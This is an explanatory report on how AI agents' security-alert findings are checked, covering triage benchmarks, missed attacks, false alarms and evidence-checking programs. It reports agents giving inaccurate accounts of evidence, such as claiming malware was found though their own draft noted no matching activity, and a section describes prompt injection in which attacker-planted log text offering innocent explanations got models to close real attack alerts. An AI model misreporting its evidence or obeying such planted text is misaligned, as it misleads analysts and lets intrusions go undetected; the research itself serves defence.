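# Trust but verify: how AI findings are checked in security operations

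## What does AI do in a security operations centre, and what needs checking?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack and responds to them. According to *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026), every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the resulting alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. In triage, an analyst makes the first decision about an alert, either closing it as harmless or escalating it for deeper investigation. AI language models now make or prepare that decision in many organisations, and wrongly closing an alert can mean that nobody investigates the attack behind it.

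### The path of an alert

Suppose a laptop on a university network connects to an outside server that criminals have used before. The firewall logs the time and the two network addresses. Log records like this, as first collected, are called raw data. Slack's security pipeline handles billions of events a day, according to the company's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*. The laptop's record goes to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from across the organisation, makes them searchable and compares them with detection rules. A rule is a stored condition, such as "any connection to an address on this list". The laptop's connection meets the condition, so the SIEM raises an alert and a ticket appears in an analyst's queue.

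Most alerts are harmless, because rule writers aim for broad coverage. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call it a "benign trigger" when a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity behind it is legitimate in that organisation. They replayed four days of recorded logs containing a known attack through a SIEM called Wazuh and sampled 1,247 of the alerts. Successful logins to a mail server accounted for 433, all harmless. A rule for web server errors produced 187, all part of the attack. A rule for the start of encrypted connections produced 276, of which 3 were part of the attack. An analyst can't identify those 3 from the rule's name, so somebody has to look at what else was going on.

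*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person does this. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC during a study of about fourteen months. For an alert like the laptop's, the analyst first looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious addresses and files. The analyst then searches the SIEM to find which internal address communicated with it around that time. Because the network assigns addresses to devices temporarily, the analyst needs a third system to find out which device had the address at that moment, and a fourth to find the device's owner. Finally, the analyst decides whether the connection was an intrusion or something harmless, such as a routine software update, writes up the evidence in the ticket, and closes or escalates it. The researchers found that this judgement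 took a small fraction of the time, while much of a shift went on copying values between browser tabs.

An AI agent can take over the copying. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs searches or other tools in several steps before it answers. The one that Banstola and colleagues built reads the ticket, works out what information is missing, calls a tool to get it, reads the result and repeats this until it can draft a report. It uses the same four kinds of system as the human analyst. It can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but cannot alter those systems. The analyst still closes the ticket, but analysts reused the agent's output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases, so any mistake they miss in the reused text becomes part of the organisation's account of what happened.

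Such a run produces a finding, which is a claim about a security event with a verdict and the evidence offered for it. Either the verdict or the evidence may be wrong. For example, the report may name the wrong owner for the laptop or cite a log record that does not exist. Even a report with no false statements can mislead if the agent never ran the search that would have exposed the attack.

### What products and in-house agents do

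Commercial agents do more than the university's. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes one that, by default, starts five minutes after an alert to allow for records that are still arriving. It first makes a quick assessment and ends the investigation if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise, it checks files and addresses against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and plans further searches from what it finds. It then labels the alert a true or false positive, with a confidence level and an explanation. An average run takes 60 seconds. By June 2026 the agent had investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Google Cloud advertises it as a way to automate closing alerts as well as analysing them.

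Microsoft made its Perception platform generally available in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview*, counted four defensive agents in the release. One triages alerts, and Microsoft (2026) says it can handle about 80% of those in a typical queue in Defender, the company's threat-detection product. That figure doesn't measure how many alerts the agent gets right. A second agent investigates confirmed threats in depth, and people approve critical actions. Banstola and colleagues found little documentation beyond marketing material on how commercial SOC assistants operate.

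Companies that built agents for their own use have published more. Anthropic (2026) runs an in-house system called CLUE, which looks at every alert before a person does. It draws on staff messages, internal documents and code as well as logs, then assigns a label and a confidence score. Anthropic reports that an investigation averages 25 tool calls, nearly 11 of them queries. Databricks, a database company, began with a single prompt that held all the alert data, but this design escalated half of the alerts. *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks* (Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino) describes how the team then built 17 agents, one for each source of alerts, that choose between "escalate", "monitor" and "close". Before any language model receives the alerts, ordinary programmed filters remove 30–95% of them, depending on the source. Elastic, a search software company,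 uses a similar order in its own SOC, where fixed queries close the obvious false alarms and agents investigate the rest.

Databricks reports that its agents had triaged over 18,000 low-severity alerts and escalated 3.2% of them by the time of its post, which *Agentic alert triage works. Anthropic and Databricks published the staffing bill* (Luft, 2026) dates to July 2026. The company also reports saving more than 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days. But it says analysts used to reach low-severity alerts only when they had time to spare, so they probably would never have worked many of those hours. The more solid gain is that each of these alerts now gets some examination.

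### How widely teams use it

The broadest figures come from SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey of 444 practitioners by a security training organisation. It found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, a category that can include software much older than language models. Only 36% had made the tools a defined part of the SOC's work, while 43% used them outside any defined workflow. Crowley, who wrote the survey report, warns that many of these analysts work without consistent checks on the tools' output.

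The adoption figures for agents come from companies with something to sell. In October, *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported that Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence vendor, had found 25% of security teams actively using agentic AI and another 20% running a pilot. Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, surveyed 250 people and found that 40% already ran AI there (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). Its competitor Dropzone AI found 39% in full production (Kelly, 2026, *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*). The questions differed, and people who answer a vendor's survey on AI may be keener on it than their peers. Answers also vary with role. In a survey by the automation vendor Swimlane, 74% of leaders and 49% of practitioners called their AI deployment extensive, although the two groups did not come from the same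 organisations (Kitson, 2026, *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*). Agents are probably in regular use at a substantial minority of SOCs and on trial at many more. The research firm Gartner has placed AI SOC agents at its "Peak of Inflated Expectations" (SC Media, 2026, *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers*).

Alert volume drives the use of AI in security operations centres. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, and that many leave nearly half of them uninvestigated. Prophet's median was nearer 100 a day, so the load evidently depends heavily on an organisation's size and on what it counts as an alert. Dropzone's respondents left 55% of alerts uninvestigated. Any fair judgement of an AI agent has to take this into account, because the alerts it assesses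 would often otherwise go uninvestigated.

### Two kinds of error and what they cost

An agent can err by judging harmless activity to be an attack (a false positive) or by judging an attack to be harmless (a false negative, or miss). Product documentation often uses "false positive" differently, to mean an alert whose detection rule fired on something harmless. If an agent wrongly labels an alert a false positive in this sense, the agent's own error is a miss.

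Several measures build on these two errors. Recall is the share of attacks that the agent catches, and the miss rate is the share it does not. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either of them is low. The base rate is the share of all alerts that are real attacks. It depends on the organisation and its detection rules, so improving the agent does not change it.

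Take 10,000 alerts of which 50 are attacks, a base rate of 0.5%, and an agent with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. On average, its decisions fall out like this:

| | Escalated | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 497.5 | 9,452.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The agent escalates about 545 alerts, and only 8.7% of them are attacks. Its F1 score is only about 0.16, even though it correctly classifies 95% of attacks and 95% of harmless alerts. The score is low because there are so many more harmless alerts than attacks that the 5% it wrongly escalates outnumber the attacks it catches. More than 99.9% of its closures are correct, but they still include two or three attacks. A high percentage of correct closures is weak evidence that an agent can detect attacks, because an agent that closed every alert unread would be right 99.5%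 of the time and catch none.

The base rate also makes it hard to apply scores from one setting to another. In the sample that Tsegai and colleagues used, 225 of the 1,247 alerts (18%) belonged to an attack. On that sample, the same imaginary agent would have a precision of about 81% and an F1 score of about 0.87, even though it would be no better or worse at telling attack alerts from the rest.

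A false positive is easier to correct than a miss. Google and Elastic both put a manual investigation at about 30 minutes, so the 498 false positives in the example take up some 250 hours of analysts' time. That is a real burden, though small beside the 5,000 hours that all 10,000 alerts would need, and the analyst who opens each alert sees that it is harmless and closes it. But when the AI wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, and the attack goes on undetected.

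Products can build this difference into their workflow. When staff report a suspicious email, Microsoft's phishing agent resolves the alert itself if it classifies the email as a false alarm, and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it classifies the email as malicious. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms, so the agent resolves far more reports itself than it leaves for an analyst.

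Misses are also harder to learn from. At Databricks, analysts' corrections have so far come from escalated tickets, where a person sees the agent's work. Shapton and colleagues say that labelling the alerts the agents chose to monitor or close is still only planned. Anthropic reports that false positives fell from roughly one in three alerts to 7%, but says it is still building a way to measure how often the agent catches what analysts would have missed, and how often it misses what they would have caught. The next section covers how often agents miss attacks in tests.

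An agent that wrongly closes one alert may still catch the intrusion, because one attack often sets off many alerts. But those alerts can be nearly identical, and an agent that misreads one may well misread the rest. In the Wazuh sample, one rule produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts.

### What "trust but verify" means here

In a SOC, trusting an agent means letting it investigate and acting on its verdicts without repeating all of its work, since repeating everything would defeat the purpose of having the agent. Verifying means testing some of its findings, or part of each finding, against something other than the agent's own claim to be right. Teams can do this in several ways. They can run a query to check that a log record the agent cites exists and contains what the agent reports. They can have a different AI model check or repeat the work, which is called cross-model verification. They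 can require a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the verdict is to be right, and let the agent close only alerts that score above a set level. They can keep the raw data so that someone can reopen a question later. They can have a person review findings, or approve certain actions before they happen. They can also reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts from the start to estimate how many attacks go undetected.

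## How does AI get security findings wrong?

In tests, AI models have closed alerts about real attacks and flagged harmless activity as malicious. Agents that had to search for their own evidence erred mostly by closing alerts about real attacks. When researchers gave models the logs directly, several flagged harmless activity far more often. Some findings also rest on bad evidence, whether the verdict is malicious or harmless.

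### Missed attacks

The most detailed figures on missed attacks come from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built on their Wazuh sample. For each of the 1,247 alerts, an agent starts with only the alert record. It can retrieve related alerts, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns and check which computer an alert came from. The agent chooses what to search for and when to stop, then closes or escalates the alert. It has no access to the dataset's record of the attack, which supplies the correct answers.

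The researchers ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, in five arrangements. In Direct-Prompt, the agent makes up to three searches and decides in one pass. In ReAct, it makes up to five searches, choosing each based on the last result. Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict. The other two arrangements add a review stage. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises its decision, and in Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers checking questions before finalising its decision.

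Every arrangement wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, did best, closing 91 of the 225. Its published scores imply that it escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but closed 70.2% of the attack alerts, partly because its review stage overturned many correct decisions. Self-Consistency sent analysts only 8.5% of all alerts, although 18% were about the attack, so it must have missed more than half of the attack alerts. A manager who counted only workload would still have considered it efficient.

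Most of the missed attacks could have been recognised. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five arrangements, which all used the same model and search tools. Only three attack alerts came from log lines that also appeared in harmless activity, apart from the time and process number. The same model missed only 3.1% in AIDA, a multi-agent system that the researchers designed in response to these results. The 40–70% range therefore describes GPT-4.1 in five common arrangements and isn't a fixed limit of the model.

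The test is also narrow. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from someone probing a website for hidden pages and vulnerable software before breaking in. Missing one of those alerts is less serious than missing the theft of a database, and we learn less from 220 similar alerts than we would from 220 different attacks. Only two alerts in the sample were about an attacker gaining administrator rights. All the alerts came from the same one of eight scenarios in a single family of datasets, and each arrangement investigated each alert only once.

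### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search, so they could examine what the agents had seen before closing an attack alert. In an example of the pattern that stood out, an attacker tries a long list of guessed page addresses on a website, and one of the failed requests sets off an alert. The agent searches the SIEM for that page address, but the attacker requested the page only once, so the search returns nothing new. The agent then treats the request as an isolated mistake and closes the alert. A search for the attacker's network address would probably have found the other requests.

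Nearly the same thing happened when the researchers replayed a second recorded attack. Even AIDA missed one alert, after an agent searched for a web path that occurred only once in the attack and got back only the original alert.

In the main test, ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt closed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. For harmless alerts, the closure rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between the two conditions.

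Across the five arrangements, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 937 were harmless and 211 were about the attack. So 82% of the closures were correct, which is no better than closing alerts in this sample at random. An empty result can be useful evidence about the exact thing the agent searched for, but none of the five arrangements included a check on whether the agent had searched for enough.

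Letting the agent search for longer did not solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. When their searches returned records, ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar shares of the attack alerts (69.7% and 72.4%), but ReAct ended up with no records more often. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, also found that access to the logs helps, as the same model judged an alert more accurately when it had a set of structured searches. They used small models and a single attack period from an earlier dataset in the same family.

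Empty searches are correlated with missed attacks but may not cause them. Alerts with few related records may be harder to judge for other reasons, and 391 of the 602 wrong closures came after at least one search had returned something. Still, the agents' behaviour is hard to defend, because they put no more work into closing an alert than into escalating it, even though misses are harder to correct. Depending on the arrangement, agents made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before closing as before escalating. In four of the five arrangements, fewer searches returned records before a closure than before an escalation. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches with results before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation.

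### Do newer models miss fewer attacks?

GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 in November 2026. The test used a simulated company of 200 people, with logs modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. Detection software grouped suspicious events into alerts, and the model received each alert with up to 25 of its events and some background on the people and devices involved.

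Gemini 4 cut false alarms by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to 3.3. It also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. Some of those attacks had set off other alerts that stayed open, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had caught were left with no open alert. An analyst working through the queue would never have known about them. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller and cheaper model, left 17 attacks with no open alert.

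In this set-up the model didn't have to search, so empty searches can't explain the losses. When Canale gave Gemini 4 search tools, it lost 9 of the 39 attacks but let through 9.3 false alarms a day. These figures come from one simulated two-day run at low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might change them.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested newer models on ALERT-BENCH, but only as part of AIDA and on 300 of the alerts. The results varied widely. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, caught all 54 attack alerts in that subset, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its escalations were correct. The researchers did not test either model in the five simpler arrangements, so nobody knows whether newer models would avoid the empty-search mistake without AIDA.

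Models that a team trains on its own past alerts also make more mistakes on new kinds of attack, which those alerts don't include. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts but withheld ten types of attack. In testing, the model wrongly closed 11% of alerts about attack types it had trained on and 36% of alerts about the withheld types. A second round of the same training reduced these rates to 2% and 13%.

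### False alarms

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found the opposite fault. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 51 scenarios made from system audit logs, which record what each program on a computer reads, writes, runs and connects to. The researchers created 25 in a lab by carrying out attack techniques and ordinary work on virtual machines. The other 26 come from OpTC, a public dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

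In one of the four tasks, which resembles triage, the model reads the logs around an alert and decides whether they show an attack. The logs are too long for many models to read at once, so the test software splits them into 400-line chunks in a compact format, and the model judges one chunk at a time. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any chunk of it. For harmless scenarios, they counted every flagged chunk as a separate false positive.

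| Model | Lab: attacks caught | Lab: harmless chunks flagged | OpTC: attacks caught | OpTC: harmless chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 18 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 0 of 21 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 |

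The two Gemini models caught every attack, but they came close to flagging every chunk, so their perfect detection is weak evidence that they can tell attacks from harmless activity. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, had a perfect score on the lab data but flagged 17% of the harmless OpTC chunks. A team that had tested it only on the lab data would have badly overestimated its accuracy. The percentages also can't be converted into false alarms per alert, because GPT-5's 12 flagged chunks could all have come from one of the ten harmless OpTC scenarios or been spread across all ten.

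To find out why the models raised so many false alarms, Anand and colleagues read the explanations for 19 false positives that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on names. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as the most damning evidence in one scenario, though OpTC's creators had labelled the activity harmless. In 17, the explanations cited the order of events, such as one program starting another. Both attackers and administrators delete logs and chain programs together.

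Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, found a similar tendency in a related task, deciding how urgently to fix software vulnerabilities. All four models they tested, which are now old, overrated the risk more often than they underrated it.

The models were too suspicious, but they also missed attacker activity. In another AuditBench task, they had to identify each time an attacker moved from one computer to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the OpTC data, finding 7 of the 19 moves, while GPT-5 found only one. So a model may flag a set of logs as suspicious and still fail to identify what the attacker did.

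The results of ALERT-BENCH and AuditBench are compatible because the tasks are so different. An ALERT-BENCH agent started with a single alert and usually closed it if it failed to find more evidence. The AuditBench models were given hundreds of log lines and had to decide whether any of them amounted to an attack. That many lines nearly always include an odd name or an unusual sequence to point to. The harmless cases also differed. About a third of the ALERT-BENCH sample consisted of successful mail logins, which are easy to dismiss, while five of the harmless OpTC scenarios in AuditBench were included because an existing detector had wrongly flagged them. The two studies also had no models in common. Neither is enough to conclude that language models in general are more prone to dismissing real attacks or to flagging harmless activity, or to predict which error a particular product will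 tend to make.

AuditBench's triage task has only ten attack scenarios, five in each of two datasets, so a single scenario changes a model's score on a dataset by 20 percentage points. The models it tested date from 2025. It also leaves out attacks that unfold over long periods, because of the cost of having models read so much data.

### Invented and misattributed evidence

Language models rarely made things up outright in the tests where they were given the evidence. In Canale's simulation, neither Gemini model cited an event that was missing from the material it received. Banstola and colleagues recorded a fabrication in only one of the 108 tickets they analysed from the university SOC.

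Errors are harder to spot when the AI cites real evidence that is unrelated to the attack. When Canale's models examined real attacks, only 56–68% of the events they cited belonged to the attack. The rest were genuine log records of other activity, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed the problem.

This led to a false finding in one ticket from the university. A Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows visitors their public internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so a detection rule raised an alert, which linked to a page about one such program as reference material. The agent reported the malware as if it had been found on the computer, even though it had noted in its own draft that no matching program activity had turned up there. The conclusion was wrong, although every item in the report could be traced to a real source.

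Models also seem to invent details more often when the prompt includes background material. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) measured this in a different task, writing detection rules for network traffic. It counts a rule as hallucinated if the rule contains a network address that was not in the material supplied, or refers to an unrelated vulnerability or exploit. The share of such rules rose from 2.81% without exploit code in the prompt to 12.91% with it. The increase was largest for models that struggled with long inputs.

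Models also mislabel things they have read correctly. In one threat research example from *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), a model copied the identifier of a software revision and presented it as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Both are long strings of letters and digits. In another example, the model gave the right catalogue number for an attack technique but the name of a different one. Such errors can cause problems later in an investigation. If an agent searches for a file using the mislabelled identifier, it will find nothing, and the ALERT-BENCH results suggest it may draw the wrong conclusion from that.

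### Missing local knowledge

Some alerts are impossible to judge from the logs alone. At the university, the agent marked 40 of the 108 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which fires when a computer uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. A tunnel would be alarming in many companies, but students on this campus run their own devices and set up tunnels all the time. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any system the agent could query, so it was reasonable for the agent to mark the alerts uncertain. Relying on the analysts' knowledge also carries some risk, because an intruder's tunnel could set off the same alert.

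*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports similar stories from interviews with 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because both can involve large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. About half of the interviewees blamed unreliable output on inadequate context. Some thought SOCs were at fault for being unable to give their models the right data. These are opinions, gathered between January 2025 and April 2026, and some may reflect older models or a limited understanding of the models.

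Measured evidence gives the practitioners' view some support. When Canale removed the tables that link people to their devices and accounts, the share of attacks that remained after triage by Gemini 3.1 flash-lite fell from 30% to 21%, with no change in false positives. A lack of context can therefore lead a model to dismiss real attacks as well as to treat the backups as suspicious.

The university's tickets don't show how often that happened there, because analysts chose which alerts to give the agent and read its report before reaching their own verdict. If both mistook an attack for something harmless, the ticket would show only that they agreed. False positives have long been the main complaint in SOCs, but as practitioners hand more work to language models, those Thurner and colleagues interviewed increasingly worry that people will miss attacks this way by relying too much on the output.

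### Text planted by an attacker

Attackers choose some of the text that appears in logs. A language model reading the logs also reads that text, so an attacker can tailor it to the model to try to get an alert closed. This is a form of prompt injection, which means hiding text in a model's input to change its behaviour. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they put to practitioners, but the practitioners kept bringing it up.

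Canale found that planted text that simply gave the model orders had little effect. It got one case past Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and none past Gemini 4. An automated attacker that could see each verdict and try again was more successful. Excluding cases the models closed without interference, flash-lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt, and three more attempts did not increase that share.

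The successful texts offered the model an innocent explanation for the activity in the logs. These are difficult to guard against because the model has to assess whether the explanation is true, even when it is instructed to treat everything in the logs as untrusted data, as Canale's models were. Real attackers rarely see a SOC's verdict on each attempt, so they would probably succeed less than 56% of the time. The first-attempt figures don't depend on such feedback, though Gemini 4's 17% is only four cases out of 24.

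Neither ALERT-BENCH nor AuditBench includes attackers who try to deceive the model. Their miss rates apply to intruders who behave as though no AI were reading the logs, and that assumption will become less safe as more SOCs use agents.

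## Which findings can be tested without asking another model?

A program that only compares the values in an AI's report with the values in the logs isn't affected by an attacker's innocent-sounding explanation. It gives the same answer every time and needs little enough computation to check every finding, including the ones that close an alert. It can confirm that the cited evidence is real and comes from the right computer at the right time, but not that the evidence justifies the verdict. Findings about software flaws allow a stronger test, because someone can run the software and see whether it fails.

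### Checks on the cited evidence

The AI first has to state its evidence in a form that a program can look up. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that does this for investigations of recorded AI agent runs. The system stores each claim with its type of evidence, a locator for the source (such as the identifier of an event or tool call) and fields for the details. Ordinary code then fetches the source and makes the comparison. In a SOC, the same approach would support five basic checks:

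| Check | What the program does | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited record exist? | Fetches it from the SIEM by its identifier | An invented log record |
| Do the quoted values occur in it? | Compares each address, file hash, user name and time with the matching field | A value copied from somewhere else |
| Did the search run? | Reads the status and number of results in the agent's tool log | A failed search that the agent reports as "nothing found" |
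| Was the log source reporting? | Compares the source's volume of records in that period with its usual volume | An empty result from a computer that had stopped sending logs |
| Do the events fit in time? | Converts all times to one time zone and compares them | A laptop blamed for a connection made before it had that network address |

A program that checks a finding against its source has to compare fields, because a string can appear in the source and mean something else. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, a model presented a software revision identifier as a file hash, which is a string computed from a file's contents that analysts use to identify the file. That identifier would pass a plain text search.

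A text search is still enough to catch outright inventions. Banstola and colleagues recorded only one fabrication at the university, in a ticket about a suspicious pattern in domain names. The agent's draft named a subdomain that fitted the pattern but appeared in neither the alert nor any tool result. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real result, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. A program could have searched the agent's stored tool results for the name before the analyst opened the draft.

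Claims that something did not happen take more checking than claims that it did. The code in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* checks the cited events when the claim is that an agent called a tool, but checks every recorded call when the claim is that it never did. "No sign of malware on this laptop" is worth little unless the search ran, covered the right machine and period, and used a working log source. Even a search that passes these checks may be a poor one. For example, the ALERT-BENCH agents that looked up a page address the attacker had requested only once could have passed them all.

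A check should sometimes return "cannot tell". *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) tested a program that examines records of messages between AI agents. The program found the planted fault in all 120 runs that had one and raised no alarm in the 120 that did not, taking a median of 1.61 milliseconds. When the researchers stopped it from using the links between records, it returned "inconclusive" for all 240 runs. That result is more impressive than the perfect score, because the program was built to find the kinds of fault planted in the test.

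Language models are more likely to guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models on saved runs of an agent that made payments at a simulated bank. The agent had listed the inputs behind each action under short labels such as "in-3", and the models had to work out which stored record it had cited. In 28 of the 64 cases, this required a table linking labels to records, which the researchers withheld. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, made an unsupported claim in 26 of the 28, but 22 of its answers were right, so a test that scored only the answers would have counted those guesses as successes. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. A SOC that wants to check citations later therefore needs to keep the link between each label and its log record.

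In *C-RE-ACT* (2026), a script compared every checkable claim in 280 AI reports on mobile network incidents with the data behind them. Only 64% of the reports passed every check, although 81% passed all the checks on the measurements they cited. Few of the errors were inventions. Of the 62 reports that omitted an affected component, 56 followed a wrong answer from one of the agent's tools. The agent had asked about the component without defining "affected". The tool answered questions in that form correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 98% for the forms it was trained on. The script could detect these omissions because it had a map of how the components were connected. A SOC rarely has a complete list of what an attacker touched, so a similar script there would find false statements more easily than omissions.

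A second model could make these comparisons, but its answers might vary. For this reason, *SOCpilot* (2026), a system that checks AI-assisted incident response against an organisation's policies, uses a rule engine. As long as the policies stay fixed, the rules work the same way even if the AI provider changes its model, and each violation leaves a record that an auditor can trace.

### The malware hash, check by check

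The false malware finding at the university shows that the results of these checks can depend heavily on how a team writes them. The agent had reported malware on a computer that contacted an address-lookup service, although the alert mentioned the malware only as reference material. That reference included the malware's file hash, which the agent had looked up on VirusTotal, a service that collects scan results for files.

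The first check would pass because the alert and the connection were both real. The second would also pass if the program searched the whole ticket for the hash, because the hash was in the reference section. It would still pass if the program searched the agent's tool results instead, because the agent had looked up the hash itself.

The program could require any claim that a file was on a computer to cite a record from that computer containing the file's hash. The draft would fail this check because no such record tied the hash to the machine. The third check would also show that the search for program activity had returned no match, which conflicts with the claim.

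The fourth check affects what the analyst can conclude from an empty result. If the computer was sending records of its program activity, the empty result is some evidence that the malware was not there. If the computer was not sending them, the finding is unsupported but could still be true. The program should therefore send the claim back for more evidence rather than change the verdict to harmless on its own.

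A team needs a rule like this for each common type of claim, such as "this user logged in" or "this computer sent data out". Even then, the agent can phrase a weak inference so that every part of it is true. If it had written only that the connection was consistent with this malware, it would have been correct, because the malware does contact such services. But plenty of legitimate software contacts them too, so deciding how much the connection should count requires judgement.

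The university's analysts faced the same problem in other tickets. They closed seven alerts as harmless after the agent had called them malicious. Banstola and colleagues consider only the malware ticket a clear error by the agent. In five of the other six, the agent and the analysts disagreed about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule for malicious traffic. Both had the same facts, so rechecking them would not have settled the disagreement. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, questions of meaning go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the cited source.

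### Findings that can be reproduced

When an AI reports a flaw in a program, it can also supply a test case, an input that should make the program fail. Anyone with the right version of the program can then run the test. Nobody can rerun an intrusion, however, to confirm that it happened.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to grade AI agents on 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. Each agent received the source code, the type of flaw and the type of error to expect, and had 90 minutes to write a working test case. The researchers ran each test case on the vulnerable version, on a version with that flaw fixed and on the latest version. They then compared several ways of deciding whether a test case had triggered the right flaw.

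The table shows how GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, performed on the 137 kernel flaws. The researchers reviewed the cases by hand and counted 106 true successes.

| Grader | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | True successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule: the vulnerable version crashes | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Strict rule: the vulnerable version crashes and the fixed version runs cleanly | 52 | 2 | 56 |
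| AI judge that reads the output from all three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 |

The strict rule missed so many because a fixed version can fail for other reasons. The test case may trigger a neighbouring bug that the fix left in place, the program may end with a harmless error code, or the test machine may fail. One valid test case triggered exactly the expected memory error in the kernel's network filtering code, but the rule rejected it because the fixed version then crashed on a related bug.

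The AI judge, which did not require a clean run, compared the file and error type in the crash report with those of the target flaw, then checked the other two runs for anything that contradicted the match. It found 49 of the 56 successes that the strict rule missed, and all of those that the strict rule caught.

The two graders also gave credit wrongly in different cases. The strict rule credited two crashes from unrelated bugs because the fixed version happened to run cleanly. The judge rejected both because the crashes did not match the target. The judge wrongly credited three crashes that occurred close to the right place, but the strict rule rejected them because they continued after the fix. Requiring both graders to agree would have credited 50 successes, all correctly, but still missed 56 others.

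The researchers decided the correct answers partly by reviewing the judge's verdicts, which may have favoured the judge, but its advantage is large enough that some error in the scoring would not erase it. The judge made no errors on the browser flaws, where crash reports gave an exact file and line and so left it less to interpret.

A test case also proves only what happens under the conditions of the test. In an earlier round, the researchers ran all the kernel test cases with full administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but when the researchers later reran those test cases as an ordinary user, 49 failed. The crashes were real, but those 49 test cases did not show that an attacker without administrator rights could cause them.

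### When a tool's output is wrong

The SEC-bench Pro judge could rely on the crash reports it read, but models that review code often work from scanner output, which can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models respond to false scanner output.

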